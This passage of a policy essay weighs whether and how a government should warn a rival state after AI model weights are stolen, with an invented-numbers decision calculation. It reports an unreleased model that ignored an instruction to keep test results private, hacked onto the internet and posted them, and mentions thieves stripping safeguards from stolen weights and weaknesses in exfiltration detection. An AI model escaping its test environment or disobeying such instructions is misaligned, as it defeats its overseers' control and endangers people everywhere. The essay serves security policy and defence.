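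A notice could still influence what happens to the copies. The holder may publish or sell them, or run the model carelessly, and the victim state has reason to discourage this even if the holder is the government that ordered the theft.

A commercial developer can monitor how people use its model and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic recently found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it banned and reported them. Anthropic could do this because Claude runs on systems it oversees, but it would not see the same questions if the user had a stolen copy.

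The thief can also remove the model's safeguards. Much of what makes a model refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could strip it out and distribute the result widely. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that once people have a model's weights, its safeguards are "effectively meaningless". He was speaking about models whose developers publish the weights, but the same applies to a stolen model. If the thief took an internal version, there may be nothing to remove, since laboratories often test internal versions that lack the public version's guardrails, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

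A developer may know of dangers in its model that a thief does not. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on a public website. Suppose thieves had copied that model a month earlier. They would have a system that could break out of its test environment, and they might run it in a ministry's network with weaker barriers than OpenAI's. If it escaped, it could reach computers in any country, including the United States.

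The United States has helped a rival handle dangerous technology before. In the early 1960s, it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, locks that prevent the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that early locks were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets. They think the same could apply to techniques that keep an AI system from copying or improving itself without approval.

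The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union had built its own bombs, while the rival here is suspected of stealing the model. Advice to a thief may help it get more out of what it stole, and Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that research on making models safer sometimes makes them more capable too. The victim can reduce this problem by describing the danger but not how to fix it. It could tell the rival that the model has broken out of isolated test environments and should stay off any connected network, without explaining how the laboratory was retraining it.

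The rival may not believe this, since a government that has lost a model has a motive to exaggerate its dangers. The victim could offer a test for the rival to run on its own copy, but a test that brings out a dangerous ability also shows how to use it. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns of this problem even when government safety institutes share testing methods with friendly counterparts. A test that shows the model trying to escape would be safer to share than one that shows it designing a pathogen.

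How much a warning matters also depends on what is already available. Moonshot admits that Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, trails the top American models, but claims that it beats some of them at rebuilding software from scratch. A thief with a year-old American model might gain little that it could not get legally, whereas an unreleased model could be well ahead of anything public. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) alleges that much of China's apparent progress comes from distillation, the extraction of capabilities from American models, but this matters less here because distillation does not yield the laboratory's unreleased system.

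### Who should hear about a stolen model

Requiring developers to report incidents sooner would help Washington warn others in time. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a law requiring developers to report an incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response and afterwards require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

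Under Ortega's plan, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a model, explaining why the public could use it without endangering the country. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident. Theft would count if the case relied on the company's own monitoring or safeguards, as it almost certainly would. But the plan covers models that the public can already use, so it might not cover the theft of an unreleased model, which is more worrying, unless lawmakers extended it.

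The agency would also need a fast way to reach the president. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, the system American agencies have used since 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Other governments have an interest in the news too, because a stolen model could be used against them. Thurnherr considers whether the British and American AI safety institutes should share reports of break-ins at leading laboratories with an international network of such institutes. Early reports would help other members prepare for misuse of a stolen model, but detailed ones could leak and show the next thief where the laboratories are weak. She concludes that the network, at least in its current form, is not the right place for detailed reports, but suggests that less detailed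 ones might be shareable. Allies could then learn which model was stolen and what it could do, without learning how the thieves got in.

The House Homeland Security Committee also makes sharing threat information one of its five groups of recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the United States should go further and prepare for "crisis diplomacy" with whoever has the weights. She imagines a single government project to build very advanced AI, with a separate office that plans for crises in as much detail as the Pentagon once planned for nuclear war. The office would be separate so that people with an interest in building AI faster could not exaggerate a rival's progress. She does not say what the diplomats should tell the thief, which depends largely on how they learned of the theft.

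### What each discovery would give away

The laboratory's logs are the safest basis for a notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists the very large size of weight files as an advantage for the defender, along with the predictability of a model's work, which is mostly multiplying matrices and producing text. The attacker's main advantage is the large volume of ordinary customer traffic to hide in each day.

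A notice based on the logs could give the times of the transfers, the address of the rented server and the name of the stolen file, all of which the thieves already know. But if the notice also shows that the laboratory noticed nothing until 40% of the file had been copied, they can judge how slowly to copy the next one. The victim should describe the last transfers it saw and leave out when it first became suspicious. It should also avoid claiming that the whole model was taken unless its logs prove it, since a false claim would show the thieves that the laboratory does not know what they took.

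Now suppose the first sign is a broker's offer to sell the weights to a company, which reports it to the FBI. The laboratory can ask the broker for a small piece of the file and compare it with the original. An exact match across thousands of numbers would confirm the theft, because a distilled imitation would have different weights, but it would not identify the thief.

If the offer appeared on a public forum, a notice that mentioned it would reveal almost nothing about how the victim found out. If the seller approached five possible buyers in private, the seller would learn from the notice that one of them was talking to the Americans. A careful seller could give each buyer a different sample of the file, and a notice that quoted one would then identify the informant. The victim can leave out the sample and the price and say that somebody is offering the model for sale, which is enough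 for an innocent government to start looking for the seller.

The hardest case is when American intelligence already has access to the rival's network. It might see that a ministry has copied the weights to a particular computer, and who uses them. No other evidence could show as clearly that the government has the model. If a notice named the computer, the ministry's technicians would search it for American software that day and also check every computer connected to it.

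The victim can instead use the intelligence only to decide whether to send a notice, and base the notice's contents on the laboratory's logs. If the access shows that the ministry has connected the stolen model to the internet, Washington could warn that anyone with a copy should keep it isolated. This warning would apply to any thief, so it would not reveal that the Americans had seen the connection. The timing could still reveal this if the warning arrived an hour after the model was connected.

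### A calculation with invented numbers

Officials have to weigh these risks against the good a notice might do, and a small calculation, using only invented numbers, illustrates how they could do it. On its scale, 0 is the result of saying nothing, and 100 would mean that the rival's government had found and deleted every copy of the weights.

Suppose the victim thinks there is a 70% chance that the suspect state ordered the theft. It can stay silent, ask the suspect state about the theft without presenting evidence, or notify it privately and present evidence.

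| Response | Worth if the state ordered the theft | Worth if it did not | Chance of losing the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Question without evidence | 5 | 40 | 10% |
| Notice with evidence | 20 | 60 | 60% |

Asking the suspected government about the theft helps the victim little if that government is guilty, though it may make the thieves more careful about using the model. Asking helps much more if the government knew nothing, because it can then begin to investigate. Sharing evidence helps in both cases, since it gives an innocent government a server to seize and shows a guilty one that denial will not end the matter. Even asking without evidence carries some risk, because the date of the question alone may help the suspect find a leak.

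Let *V* be the value of the source on the same scale. If *V* is 100, officials would be indifferent between keeping the source and having the theft completely undone. The expected value of each response is its average worth, weighted by the 70% and 30% chances, minus the chance of losing the source multiplied by *V*:

Question: (0.7 × 5) + (0.3 × 40) − 0.1*V* = 15.5 − 0.1*V*

Evidence: (0.7 × 20) + (0.3 × 60) − 0.6*V* = 32 − 0.6*V*

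Before counting the source, evidence is worth 16.5 more than the question. But it raises the chance of losing the source by 50 percentage points, so it is better only when half of *V* is less than 16.5, that is, when *V* is below 33. The question is better than silence when a tenth of *V* is less than 15.5, that is, when *V* is below 155. Above that, the victim should say nothing.

The three discoveries would lead to different responses if the sources were worth, for instance, 5, 60 and 200.

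| How the victim found out | *V* | Question | Evidence | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's logs | 5 | 15.0 | 29.0 | Evidence |
| Informant who received a seller's offer | 60 | 9.5 | −4.0 | Question |
| Access inside the rival's network | 200 | −4.5 | −88.0 | Silence |

For the logs, losing the source means the thieves learn to avoid the laboratory's alarm. The value is so low because the laboratory would have to improve the alarm after a theft anyway.

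### Changing the 70%

If *p* is the chance that the state ordered the theft, the victim should show evidence when *V* is below 40 − 10*p* and ask a question when *V* is between 40 − 10*p* and 400 − 350*p*.

| Chance that the state ordered it | Show evidence if *V* is below | Say nothing if *V* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37 | 295 |
| 50% | 35 | 225 |
| 70% | 33 | 155 |
| 90% | 31 | 85 |
| 100% | 30 | 50 |

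The middle column changes little as the state's guilt becomes more likely, because showing evidence is worth 15 more than asking a question if the state is guilty and 20 more if it is innocent. The decision to show the evidence therefore depends mostly on the source. The right-hand column changes a great deal, because a question helps most when the government knew nothing.

With these numbers, a victim has less reason to send a private message as it grows more confident. Governments, however, usually want to be surer before they speak. That makes sense for a public accusation, where a mistake is embarrassing and may bring retaliation, but a private question asked in error does much less harm.

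The seller's offer should also lower the 70% chance that the state ordered the theft, because a state that wanted the model for itself would seldom let anyone sell it. Suppose such an offer would follow one in ten thefts ordered by a state and six in ten of the others. The chance would then fall to 28%, and a question would be worth 30.2 − 0.1*V* and evidence 48.8 − 0.6*V*. With an informant worth 60, the question would still be best, at 24.2 against 12.8, but it would be worth far more than before.

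The table is less reassuring if a guilty state hunts harder for the source, because confidence then affects the choice of evidence as well. The 60% risk could be a weighted average of 75% if the state is guilty and 25% if it is innocent. Nothing changes at a 70% chance of guilt. At 90%, the victim should show evidence only if the source is worth less than 26, while at 30% it can do so up to 62.

This gives the victim a reason to ask before showing evidence. Suppose an innocent government would give a helpful answer 80% of the time, and a guilty one would fake a helpful answer 30% of the time. A helpful answer would lower the chance of guilt from 70% to 47%, and an evasive one would raise it to 89%. With the uneven risks, the limit for showing evidence would rise to 46 after a helpful answer and fall to 26 after an evasive one. Officials with a source worth 40 would therefore ask their question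 and show the evidence only if the answer was helpful. The drawback is that the thieves could make more copies while the victim waited for the reply.

The case for speaking is stronger if the model is dangerous. Suppose the message also warns that the model tends to escape from isolated systems, and this warning is worth another 25 if the guilty state is running the model. The value of the question rises to 33 − 0.1*V* and that of the notice with evidence to 49.5 − 0.6*V*. Silence is now best only if the source is worth more than 330, so a victim with a source worth 200 inside the rival's network should send the warning. But evidence is still worth including only if the source is worth less than 33, because the ministry can keep the model off the internet without knowing how the Americans found the theft.

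### What the numbers leave out

Setting silence at 0 leaves out what the victim could learn by continuing to watch, which favors silence, and the danger of leaving a hazardous model in use without a warning, which favors notification. Either could be larger than anything in the table.

The calculation also assumes that the suspect state either ordered the theft or is innocent. A state may instead have tolerated the theft without ordering it, or bought the weights afterwards from criminals. Shown evidence, such a government might shut down the thieves but keep the model. That would be worth more to the victim than a denial, since it would lower the chance of a sale to anyone else, but much less than the 60 assumed for an innocent government.

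The sum also leaves out other countries and later thefts. A private message does not help another laboratory that the same thieves have already broken into, so the victim may have to warn that laboratory separately, and each extra recipient increases the risk to the source. If the models of deterrence are right, the suspect's next decision will depend partly on what it learns about the victim's ability to identify thieves, but the sum treats a notice that reveals a weakness the same as one that reveals a strength.

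*V* is the hardest number to obtain. The intelligence agency that runs the source knows the most about it but has an interest in keeping it, while the laboratory wants its model back and may not know the source exists. If each were asked for a single figure, they would probably disagree widely. Asking the agency for a range would be more useful. If it put the source's value between 40 and 150, officials who accepted the other numbers could send the question without settling the disagreement, because sending it is the best choice anywhere in that range.
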